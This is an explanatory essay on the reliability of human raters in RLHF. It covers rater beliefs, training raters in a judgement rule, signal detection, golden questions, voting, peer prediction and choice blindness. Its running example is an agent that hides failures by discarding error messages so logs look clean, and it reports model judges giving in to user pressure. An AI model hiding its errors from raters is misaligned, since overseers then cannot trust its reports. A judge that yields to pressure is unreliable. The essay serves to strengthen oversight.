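A rater might compare two clips of a car driving to the same destination, one by a short road along a cliff and the other by a longer road inland. Both drives go well. Whether the cliff road was the better choice depends on how well the car will drive after training, which neither clip shows. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that raters' beliefs about the agent's abilities affect their preferences.

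One study tested this with videos from a driving simulator. Participants recruited through the platform Prolific judged 15 pairs of videos in which the car always drove legally. In each pair, one video showed faster driving that could end badly if the car executed it imperfectly, and the other showed slower driving with more room for error. Before judging, a third of the participants watched the car overtake safely and obey traffic laws, a third watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest saw no video. All the groups knew that their preferences would be used to improve a self-driving car, and knowing this may itself change how people answer.

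The researchers collected data from 259 people, of whom 146 passed the attention and quality checks. They then removed eight at random to make the groups equal, leaving 46 in each. For each person, they averaged only the answers given with extreme confidence.

People who had watched the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had watched the safe video (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. For a random pair with one person from each group, the probability that the crash viewer is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the safe-video viewer is. Neither group differed detectably from people who saw no video (p = 0.229 for the crash and 0.847 for the safe drive). The study therefore shows that opposite videos lead to different preferences, but it doesn't establish how much either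 video changes preferences on its own.

The crash may also have reminded people of accidents in general without changing their opinion of this particular car. The written comments are some evidence against that explanation, since a language model rated the crash viewers' comments as less favourable to the car's abilities. The restriction to very confident answers is a harder problem. The videos could have changed which answers people felt confident about, and the researchers would then have been comparing different selections of answers.

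Dandekar and colleagues say raters should have in mind the best policy that training can realistically produce. For example, if a car will never drive perfectly, raters should not judge it against a perfect driver. The paper tests this with simulated raters and an agent that crosses a grid with cliffs and makes some of its moves at random. When half of the moves were random, raters who knew this produced an agent with an average return of −7.36, while raters who assumed no random moves produced one with −8.45. When no moves were random, raters who knew this produced an agent with an average return of 7.92, while raters who believed half were random produced one with 3.47.

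The correct belief was best at three of the four levels of randomness they tried. The exception was an agent that made 10% of its moves at random, where raters who assumed a flawless agent did better than raters who knew the truth, by 3.11 to 1.47. The paper also has a theorem that limits the damage from a mistaken belief. If the rater misjudges the value of an action by at most δ, the trained policy loses at most

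$$\frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma}$$

where γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. When γ is 0.9, an error of one point can cost up to ten. The proof assumes one-step clips, raters who never choose inconsistently, and a trained policy that respects every label, so this is a worst case for a very tidy setting.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of labelling. Fresh clips are better than a single demonstration at the start, because the agent changes. However, the developer has to choose the clips fairly, since raters who watch only successful installations will trust the next silent log more than they should. Clips that show only logs also hide the same faults as the material the raters are about to judge.

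### Teaching a rule of judgement

Two raters who agree on all the facts can still choose differently if they apply different rules. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* used a game in which a van drives across a grid. Each move subtracts a point, a coin adds one, reaching the destination adds 50, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Some road surfaces and obstacles subtract extra points. Most clips shown to raters were three moves long.

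One possible rule is to prefer the clip with the higher score so far, which researchers call its partial return. Another is to prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the amount by which the van's decisions reduced the best final score it could have achieved:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

Here the sum is the score during the clip, and V* is the highest score that the van can earn from a given position. Suppose the van starts eight moves from its destination, so it can earn 42 points at best. In clip A it takes a detour to collect a coin, scores −2 and ends up nine moves away. It can now finish with at most 39 points, so its regret is 3. In clip B it drives straight towards the destination, scores −3 and ends up five moves away. It can still finish with 42 points, so its regret is 0. Someone judging by the score during the clip prefers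 A, while someone judging by regret prefers B.

The choice of rule matters because raters cannot see anything after the third move. Raters who go by regret have to work out what could happen next, while those who go by the score so far ignore it.

The researchers taught all participants the point values, then tried three ways of getting them to follow a particular rule. They showed one group the relevant quantities beside each clip, trained another to apply the rule, and changed only the question for a third. The table compares the share of choices that matched the rule exactly in each group with the share in a group that received no such help.

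| What the researchers did | Rule | People with and without help | Match without help | Match with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the quantities | Score so far | 39 and 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showed the quantities | Regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained, same game | Score so far | 10 and 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Trained, same game | Regret | 10 and 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained, new game | Score so far | 10 and 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
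| Trained, new game | Regret | 10 and 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | Score so far | 9 and 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 and 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Reworded, game with chance | Change in prospects | 10 and 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Reworded, game with chance | Regret | 10 and 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

When participants saw the quantities for either rule, about three quarters of their choices followed that rule, although nobody told them to use the numbers. Developers can't normally show raters these numbers, because calculating them requires the true rewards, and a developer who had those would not need preference labels. The experiment was also less rigorous than the later ones, since the groups judged different pairs of clips and the researchers lost the data from the people they had excluded.

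A developer could train raters in practice. Participants learned to calculate the quantity, then practised on three sets of six pairs. They labelled the first set without guidance. The researchers then explained the rule with a worked example, gave feedback on the other two sets, and explained between those sets how not to judge. For the real labels, they replaced the general question "Which path do you prefer?" with one that named the taught quantity, so the results reflect both the training and the new question. In the same game, the trained groups matched both rules about 75% of the time.

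Participants learned a rule in the van game, then applied it in a spaceship game with different point values. When people were trained to judge by the score so far, their answers matched that rule 86.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% without training, so a simple rule carried over well. Training people to judge by regret made no difference.

The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. On a seven-point scale where 1 meant that focusing was very easy, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the score group 1.2. The difference was statistically significant, but 2.4 is close to the easy end, so fatigue may be only part of the explanation. Untrained people already matched the regret rule 72.9% of the time, which left less room for training to help. The regret group also rated its ability to calculate the quantity it was taught at 4.6 out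 of 7, compared with 6.0 in the score group, so some of its members may have tried to follow the rule but miscalculated.

Rewording the question is the easiest change to make, but its effects were the least predictable. When raters were asked which path had better immediate outcomes, the share of labels matching the score rule rose from 54.8% to 65.2%, but asking which path reflected better decision-making did not increase matches with the regret rule.

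In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, the researchers also tried a rule that counts luck, favouring the clip that most improves the van's prospects even if entering the tunnel was a bad gamble. To encourage this rule, they asked which path people would prefer to start with. A statistical test that allowed for inconsistent choices found no reliable shift towards it, but a significant shift towards regret. The researchers had chosen the questions for an earlier experiment by ranked-choice voting among themselves, and even careful wording can evidently push raters towards an unintended rule.

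These results are tentative because the groups were small. Each person in the training and rewording experiments labelled 50 pairs, and the significance tests treated those labels as independent. The researchers also excluded many people who failed the comprehension checks. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the untrained group, 9 of 19 from the score group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group. In the first rewording experiment, they excluded 33 of 60. A developer who kept everyone's labels would probably see weaker results.

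Following a rule more closely does not guarantee a better policy either. In the van game, labels from people trained in the score rule led to near-best performance less often than labels from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to a technical difficulty in recovering the rewards under that rule. Participants trained in the score rule rated their agreement with it at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for regret in the other trained group. Their labels partly reflect obedience, which is fine if the developer chose a good rule. But raters taught to prefer the log with fewer errors will consistently reward an agent that hides its errors.

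### Why a warning can raise suspicion without improving judgement

Raters who are warned about hidden errors will probably report more faults. The warning may have made them better at telling faulty logs from sound ones, or just more willing to call any log faulty. Researchers can tell these effects apart using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people look for faint or uncertain signals.

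In the theory, each log gives the rater an impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty logs seem more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. The rater reports a fault whenever the impression passes some threshold. A hit is a faulty log that she reports, and a false alarm is a sound log that she reports. From the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F, we can calculate how well she tells the logs apart, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", and where she sets her threshold, written c:

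$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 30% becomes −0.52 and 10% becomes −1.28. A d′ of zero means the rater cannot tell the two kinds of log apart, and a lower c means she needs less evidence to report a fault.

The table compares two invented sets of instructions with a plain version. One set adds only a warning, and the other teaches raters to recognise the command that redirects error messages.

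| | Plain instructions | Warning only | Taught what to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| False alarms | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| d′ | 0.76 | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Threshold c | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Reported logs that are faulty, if one log in ten is | 25% | 18% | 36% |

The warned raters catch many more faults than raters with plain instructions, but their d′, which measures how well they distinguish faulty logs from sound ones, is slightly lower. If they had only lowered their threshold for reporting a fault and kept a d′ of 0.76, they would have caught 53% of the faults at the same false alarm rate. Among 1,000 logs of which 100 are faulty, the warned raters report 50 of the faulty logs and 225 of the sound ones, while raters with plain instructions report 30 and 90.

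Overall accuracy can hide this. If half the logs in a test are faulty, warned raters are right 62.5% of the time and unwarned raters 60%, so the warning seems to help. If one in ten is faulty, accuracy drops from 84% to 72.5% with the warning. The developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the warning by changing the mix of logs.

With preference labels, the rater compares two logs and doesn't have to call either one faulty. If one log is faulty, the other is sound, and she picks whichever seems less suspicious, a general rise in suspicion affects both equally and doesn't change her choice. The theory then predicts that she picks the sound log with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. That probability is 70% with plain instructions and 68% with the warning.

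If one log shows a failure and the other doesn't mention one, a suspicious rater will mark down only the second for what it might hide. A warning can then change many labels and improve some of them. It can also lead raters to reward pointless attempts and needlessly long logs, as overly suspicious raters did in the installation examples.

Lie detection is the closest task to judging unobserved behaviour that psychologists have studied at length. In *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (2016), Valerie Hauch and colleagues combined some 30 studies that compared trained people with untrained ones. Training improved overall accuracy by a small to medium amount. Where studies reported lies and truths separately, trained people recognised more lies than untrained people and about as many truths. Some of the training therefore seems to have taught people to tell lies from truths,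 since training that only made them more suspicious should have made them worse at recognising truths. Training that focused on the content of statements worked better than training in gestures or tone of voice.

This favours instructions that teach raters what a fault looks like over instructions that tell them to be careful. The comparison with lie detection is limited, because a liar's words may contain traces of the lie, but an error message that the computer discarded leaves nothing in the log. If a faulty log and a sound one are identical, raters cannot tell them apart (d′ is zero), and any instruction that raises the hit rate raises the false alarm rate by the same amount.

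Priming can also work through mood or other influences that carry no information about the task. *Priming for Better Performance in Microtask Crowdsourcing Environments* (Morris, Dontcheva and Gerber, 2012) points out that such effects are often short-lived, which may be why software designers have made little use of them. This matters less when the task is also short. *Affect and Creative Performance on Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Morris, Dontcheva and colleagues, 2013) examined priming workers' mood and selecting workers by mood as ways to increase creativity. Looking for faults is different from creative work, and a rater's mood provides no evidence about behaviour the rater cannot see, such as discarding an error message.

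Some priming effects fade quickly, which is a reason to check whether a warning at the start of a session still influences how raters label the fiftieth log. Raters may also bring expectations from the task they did just before, which the developer of the current task knows nothing about.

### Testing the instructions

A developer can test how instructions affect raters by randomly assigning them different versions of the instructions and comparing their accuracy on logs whose hidden facts the developer knows. To make these logs, the developer runs the agent on a computer that records everything, including discarded messages and whether the software works afterwards. Raters see only what they would see in the real task, and the developer scores their answers against the full record.

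For the CUDA task, the versions could be the three in the table above. The plain version is needed because a difference between the two altered versions wouldn't show which one changed people's answers, as happened with the driving videos. The pay, the time limit, the set of logs and everything else should stay the same. Each rater should see only one version, because a warning read in one could still affect their answers in another.

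The logs should include some that are sound but look suspicious and some that are faulty but look clean. Some faults should differ from those in the worked examples, to show whether raters have learned to look for faults in general or only for the ones they saw. If the instructions will be used for several tasks, the test should include a task that the training did not cover, because in the van and spaceship experiments one rule carried over to a new task and another did not.

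Raters should give their preference first, as they would in the real task, and then say whether they think each log hides a fault. Asking about faults first would warn them and spoil the plain version. Even in this order, all the raters will have worked out after the first few logs that the developer is interested in faults. A cautious developer would put the fault questions in a separate block at the end, or give them to a different random group.

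Hits and false alarms need separate counts and a lot of data. Suppose each version in the table gets 100 judgements of faulty logs and 100 of sound ones. The rise in false alarms from 10% to 25% would be fairly clear, at nearly three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation). The fall in d′ from 0.76 to 0.67 would be less than a third of its standard error, too small to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall with a standard test at the 5% level, the developer would need more than 9,000 judgements each of faulty and sound logs per version.

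The developer can quickly learn that a warning has made raters more suspicious, but will have trouble proving that it made them slightly worse at telling logs apart. A large improvement is easier to detect. With 200 judgements of each kind, the increase from 0.76 to 1.28 for raters who learned what to look for would be about two and a half times its standard error.

These figures assume that judgements are independent. Judgements from one person tend to resemble each other, so 100 people who judge two logs each provide more information than four people who judge fifty each. The analysis should also include everyone the developer assigned to a version, or at least report how many dropped out or failed the checks in each. Otherwise a version could seem to work because the raters who found it confusing dropped out.

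Finally, the developer should analyse the results separately for each kind of fault, because an average d′ of 0.76 could combine one fault that raters spot easily with another that they never spot. If raters report faulty and sound logs equally often under every version of the instructions, the log probably doesn't contain the information they need, and the money is better spent changing what they see.

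## Cross-checking raters' answers

A developer can compare each label with a known answer, the same rater's earlier answer, or other raters' answers. These checks are good at catching raters who guess or don't read, but much worse at catching mistakes that careful raters share, such as assuming that something didn't happen because the log doesn't record it.

### Questions with known answers

The cheapest check is to mix a few pairs with known answers, often called golden questions, into the ordinary work. In a preference task, these pairs need obvious answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference tasks typically have no "true label", because raters may legitimately want different things.

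A model from Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, helps to explain why the answer should be obvious. In one version, a rater judges a pair carefully with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. If careful raters give the expected answer with probability q, her chance of giving it is

$$\theta q + \frac{1-\theta}{2}$$

When q is 95%, a rater who is always careful gets 95% of the golden questions right, one who is careful half the time gets 72.5%, and one who always guesses gets 50%. Twenty questions are usually enough to tell the careful rater from the guesser. When q is 60%, the careful rater gets 60% right, and the developer would need about 200 questions to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. Liu and colleagues also want golden questions to resemble the ordinary ones, since raters who can spot them could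 answer only those carefully.

One proposal is to pay a bonus to raters who pass a statistical test on golden questions. Because raters adjust their effort to the test, extra questions help slowly, at a rate of 1/√(n log n) for n questions, whereas errors in an ordinary test shrink exponentially. In experiments on Prolific, golden questions revealed more about raters' behaviour than instructed manipulation checks, which tell people to tick a particular answer to show they are reading.

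Workers seem to like bonuses more than other controls. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, analysed answers from 148 Mechanical Turk workers, of whom 73.0% said that a bonus would increase their effort. Some added that this depends on whether they trust the client to pay it. Minimum response times did worse, with 41.5% saying they spent the extra time on other things and 22.4% saying a client had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast.

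A golden question works only if its expected answer is right. When a fault is hidden, careful raters may disagree, in which case the pair doesn't qualify as a golden question, or they may agree on the wrong answer, as with the hovering robot hand. Liu and colleagues use a reward model to help choose golden questions, and a reward model trained on earlier labels could rate the hovering hand as better with high confidence. If that pair became a golden question, a rater who noticed the trick would fail the check and lose her bonus. Passing the check mostly shows that a rater pays attention and judges what she can see as the developer expects. To test more than that, the developer needs pairs whose hidden facts somebody has recorded.

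### Asking the same rater twice

Repeating a question takes one extra label and doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The developer should leave enough time for raters to forget the pair before repeating it, and swap the left and right positions to catch raters who favour one side of the screen.

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When the first preference was slight, they did so in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%), which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few cases. The researchers then used only the strong preferences to test their models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also found inconsistent ratings in two published datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms.

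A rater may give the same answer twice only 68% of the time even if she has a settled view of every pair. If she expresses that view 80% of the time, the chance that her two answers match is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Some of this inconsistency will average out over many labels.

The check assumes that a good judgement is one the rater would make again, so a rater who is always misled by a clean log will pass it. Dropping the slight preferences could even make the remaining labels less reliable. A rater who is vaguely suspicious of a clean log may record a slight preference, while one who suspects nothing records a strong one. Keeping only strong preferences would then remove the labels from the more suspicious raters.

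### Several raters for each pair

Majority voting multiplies the cost of labelling by the number of raters, but it makes independent mistakes much rarer if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong.

Suppose one pair in ten has a hidden fault. Raters are right 80% of the time on pairs where everything important is visible, but only 30% of the time on pairs with a hidden fault, because the faulty behaviour looks better. They make their mistakes independently. For five raters who are each right with probability p, the chance that at least three are right is

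$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

With p at 80% this is 94%, and with p at 30% it is 16%. The table adds the result for 25 raters.

| | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when everything is visible | 80% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| Right when there is a hidden fault | 30% | 16% | 2% |
| Right overall | 75% | 86% | 90% |
| Wrong labels that involve a hidden fault | 28% | 62% | Nearly all |

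With five raters, overall accuracy rises from 75% to 86%, but the raters also reward the hidden fault in 84% of the pairs where it matters, up from 70%. A policy that learns from these labels therefore gets a clearer signal to hide its faults, even though the higher overall accuracy gives the developer good reason to think the money was well spent.

Requiring all five raters to agree doesn't eliminate errors involving hidden faults. The raters agree on about 31% of pairs, and about one in twenty of those unanimous labels is wrong. 98% of the wrong labels involve a hidden fault, because five raters working independently very rarely all make a mistake about something they can see.

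Real raters also share mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people on Prolific to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, almost the same as in the invented example. A majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. If every sentence had been equally hard and every mistake independent, a majority vote of five raters would have been right about 90% of the time. Ties and uneven numbers of ratings explain some of the gap, but the gap also suggests that some sentences misled most of the people who checked them.

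Disagreement is common in preference data too. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair. In HelpSteer2, which has three to five raters per pair, the figure was 24%. A developer who keeps only the majority's answer discards the evidence of this disagreement. When one rater in five objects to a clean log, she may have made a mistake, or she may know how to recognise a redirected error message. Reading a sample of the dissenters' reasons costs little compared with hiring the extra raters.

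### Estimating each rater's accuracy

Some raters are better than others, but a majority vote counts them all equally. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. The method starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each rater gives each wrong answer, uses those error rates to recalculate which answers are probably right, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

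If there are two equally likely answers and a rater is right with probability p on both, her vote should count in proportion to

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rater with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20, and one with 60% accuracy gets 0.41. The first can therefore outvote four raters like the second, whose weights add up to 1.62.

Cross-checking works well for finding people who click at random, since their answers don't predict anyone else's. It assumes that, once the right answer is known, raters' mistakes are independent of one another. A hidden fault breaks this assumption because it misleads many raters at once.

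Adding a few experts to a large crowd from the earlier example shows the effect. The experts are no better than the others on visible matters, but they are right 90% of the time on hidden faults. With many ordinary raters, the software will nearly always choose the majority's answer. Ordinary raters match that answer 80% of the time on visible matters and 70% of the time on hidden faults, so the software estimates their accuracy at 79%. The experts match it only 10% of the time on hidden faults, so their estimate is 73%. The software would therefore give the experts about a quarter less weight than everyone else, although their true accuracy is 81%, compared with 75% for the ordinary raters.

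Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, brought a related method to preference labels. Their software records each choice as +1 or −1 and measures how raters' choices vary together across all the pairs. From this it calculates a weight v for each rater and takes the sign of the weighted sum:

$$\hat{y}_k = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i v_i\, f_i(k)\Big)$$

Here f_i(k) is rater i's choice on pair k. The method, called the Spectral Meta-Learner, has no settings to adjust and takes a few lines of code.

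Chhan and colleagues tested the weighted vote on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters, most of whom made mistakes on 15% to 40% of pairs. It made fewer errors than the majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to four percentage points. It helped most when raters differed a lot in accuracy. In one such crowd, simulated robots trained on the weighted labels performed better than those trained on majority labels.

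These results come from tests with no real people. They depend on raters making errors independently and on most raters sharing one idea of good behaviour. Every rater also has to label every pair, which is unusual on a crowd platform.

Another of their experiments is more promising for finding hidden faults. Eleven simulated raters wanted a hopping robot to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the weights separated the two groups without any information about who wanted what. The separation disappeared once the robot had learned to do both, because the groups no longer disagreed. Raters who recognise a hidden fault might stand out in the same way, by repeatedly disagreeing with the rest about certain logs. The developer could not tell from the weights which group was right, but would know which raters to ask. The signal would probably be weak if only one pair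 in ten had a hidden fault.

### Paying raters to match each other

A developer who can't check raters' labels can still pay each rater based on how their labels compare with other raters' labels. Economists call this peer prediction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends thinking about RLHF in terms of peer prediction, because payment affects which preferences raters report.

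The simplest rule pays a rater whenever her answer matches that of another rater, chosen at random. If she expects others to answer honestly, honesty is often her best guide to what they will say. But other strategies can pay better if enough people adopt them. One response is to subtract the amount of agreement that we would expect by chance, given how often each person uses each answer. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describe several versions, including

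$$\text{score} = \mathbf{1}[\text{match}] - \sum_s F_i(s)\,F_j(s)$$

where the first term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and F_i(s) is how often rater i gives answer s on other pairs.

The next table shows the results of both rules for the invented example, at 10 cents per point, assuming that the shorter log is on the left half the time and on the right half the time.

| What all the raters do | Average pay for matching | Average pay after the correction |
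|---|---|---|
| Read both logs and answer honestly | 6.7 cents | 1.7 cents |
| Always choose the log on the left | 10 cents | 0 cents |
| Always choose the shorter log | 10 cents | 5 cents |

The correction removes the reward for always clicking on the left. It still rewards raters who judge logs by length, because their answers vary from pair to pair but agree perfectly with one another's. These raters earn about three times as much as the honest raters and barely have to read the logs.

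Gao and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If raters can all see a cue that takes little effort to check, no payment rule based only on their reports, and designed without knowledge of how their information is distributed, can guarantee that honest effort earns raters the most. Their examples include judging an essay by its grammatical mistakes. For the CUDA task, the obvious cue is whether the log contains an error message.

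The experimental evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people reported truthfully and one in which they colluded. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the collusion study, in which Mechanical Turk workers played a simple peer-prediction game. The workers soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid better, and they reported less truthfully than people who had no incentive to be truthful. They played many rounds and could see what each combination of answers would earn. Raters who don't know the payment rule, or who do only a few tasks, would find it harder to coordinate.

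Many of these rules also make assumptions about the participants. One classical guarantee requires them to start from the same beliefs, which *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls unrealistic. That paper proves that a large and varied pool of participants can make up for differences in belief. Most guarantees also concern a rater's average score. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that this is enough only if raters value each extra point equally. A rater who gets a bonus for passing a threshold may do better with a risky strategy. Zhang and colleagues offer a stricter rule for questions with two possible answers, which suits preference labels.

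Gao and colleagues prefer a simpler scheme in which a trusted evaluator checks a random share of the items. Raters earn more for agreeing with the evaluator on those items and receive a fixed payment for the rest. Honest effort can then be a rater's best strategy whatever the other raters do. They prove that this scheme needs fewer trusted checks than one that combines checking with peer prediction, under a condition that the peer-prediction rules they examined satisfy.

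No payment rule can make raters report something they don't know. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) notes that peer prediction aims to get people to report what they actually observed, whatever that is. If a rater thinks a silent log means success, a perfect payment rule will get her to report success.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Asking raters to predict how others will vote can sometimes reveal that a minority knows something the majority doesn't. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed selecting the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if most people voted for another.

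Suppose 100 raters compare log A, which looks clean because the agent hid a failure, with log B, in which the agent honestly reports a failure. B is the better answer. In the first case below, 30 raters recognise the hidden failure and realise that most other raters will miss it. In the second, no rater knows about the hidden failure, and 30 choose B because they like detailed logs.

| | Votes for B | Average prediction for B |
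|---|---|---|
| **Some raters know** | | |
| 30 who recognise the hidden failure | 30 | 30% |
| 70 who do not | 0 | 10% |
| All 100 | 30 | 16% |
| **Nobody knows** | | |
| 30 who like detailed logs | 30 | 40% |
| 70 who do not | 0 | 28% |
| All 100 | 30 | 32% |

The votes are the same in both cases, so a majority vote picks A each time. In the first case, B gets 30% of the vote, more than the predicted 16%, so the new rule picks B. In the second, B gets slightly fewer votes than people expected, so the rule wrongly picks A.

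The rule works in the first case because the informed raters know both that the log hides a failure and that others will be fooled, while the uninformed majority expects almost everyone to agree with it. If nobody knows about the failure, the predictions reflect only people's tastes, and small errors in those predictions decide the result. The rule can also fail when informed raters overestimate how many others know about the failure. If the 30 informed raters predicted 90% for B, the average prediction for B would be 34%, and the rule would pick A.

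Prelec had already used votes and predictions to set payments in 2004, in a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Someone who gives answer k and predicts a share y_j for each answer j receives

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

where x̄ is the actual share of votes, ȳ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions, and α is a positive number. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions. In the first case above, the first part is worth 0.77 for choosing B and −0.18 for choosing A.

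Asking raters to predict other raters' answers makes each question longer. Five raters are also too few, since one vote changes the result by 20 percentage points. Gao and colleagues note that the original truth serum guarantees an honest equilibrium only with infinitely many people, though later versions work with fewer. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes using a language model to estimate how answers correlate, so that people don't have to make predictions. For hidden faults, the surprisingly popular rule is probably most useful on a small set of important pairs, with a crowd that includes some people who know the software well.

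### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

Developers sometimes ask raters to explain their choices, hoping to catch mistakes. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), a single-author preprint, suggests that people often fail to notice when the choice they are explaining isn't theirs.

Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After some of the choices, they saw the chosen answer alone on a new page and were asked to explain why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that labelled it as the participant's choice. Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%, 95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs.

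One participant chose an accurate explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Only 42 of the 200 explanations (21%) clearly fitted the swapped answer in this way. Another 69 (34.5%) fitted the answer the participant had chosen, although the participant did not object to the page. A further 71 were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models did the initial coding and counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly said so. Some participants may have noticed without objecting, and nine who never objected described the swap when asked about it later.

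This experiment tested people's memory of their own choices and included no hidden behaviour. In ordinary labelling, the software saves the choice as soon as the rater makes it, so missing a later swap doesn't make the label wrong. The experiment is evidence against using raters' explanations to check their labels. If a programming error reversed some of the labels, few raters would say so when asked to justify them. The sample was small, and the confidence interval is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if each person's four trials were independent.

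Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges on 200 pairs. After a model had chosen an answer and given its reasons, the next message calmly thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. When the first reply contained only the choice, four models accepted the claim significantly more often. The largest change was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six models still almost never accepted it. When a message instead pressed the model to reconsider, saying that the other answer was much better, the median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the thirteen models with valid results.

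The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are well behind the leading systems of late 2026, so these rates may be out of date. Even so, a developer who uses a model to review labels should avoid telling it which answer to expect.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In the third part of the study, Wu reversed a random share of the training labels and measured the effect on reward models, mainly by the average gap between their scores for preferred and rejected answers. The gap halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were reversed for one with 2 billion. Accuracy on test pairs with unaltered labels barely changed.

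The Bradley-Terry formula explains much of this. If one answer should score 1 point higher than another, reversing 10% of the labels lowers its share of the choices from 73% to 68%, which shrinks the gap to 0.78 points. The better answer still scores higher, so accuracy, which only measures the order, can stay the same. The table compares the predicted gap with the loss of accuracy that Wu measured in the smaller model.

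| Labels reversed | Gap the formula predicts, if the true gap is 1 | Measured loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 0.57 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.37 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

The formula predicts that a true gap of 1 point shrinks by half when 23.5% of labels are wrong, a rate between Wu's two results.

Losing half the signal to random mistakes is therefore less serious than it sounds, because such mistakes shrink the scores but mostly leave them in the right order, and more labels can help to recover that order. Which labels are wrong matters more. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the signal almost vanished, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact.

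Wu also checked the effect on behaviour. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model picked the best from increasingly large sets of them. A reward model trained on unaltered labels judged the selected answers. When half of the selecting model's training labels were wrong, its choices were no better than random ones, but the scores it gave them kept rising as it chose from more answers. This process is simpler than full RLHF, and the reward models were much smaller than production models, which Wu says typically have 7 to 70 billion parameters or more.

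Hidden faults are harder to detect than Wu's reversed labels. Wu's test labels stayed the same when the training labels changed. In practice, the same kind of rater usually supplies both sets of labels, so if raters prefer silent logs in training, they also prefer them in the test. A reward model that learns this preference therefore gets a higher accuracy score.

### Second opinions from a model

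A developer can give raters a model's assessment of the behaviour before they decide. In the study by Jain and colleagues, an AI assistant searched the web for evidence about each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The assistant was right 87.7% of the time on its own, so the researchers used its verdicts when its confidence was high and gave raters the 280 sentences on which its confidence was lowest. It was right on only 60.5% of those.

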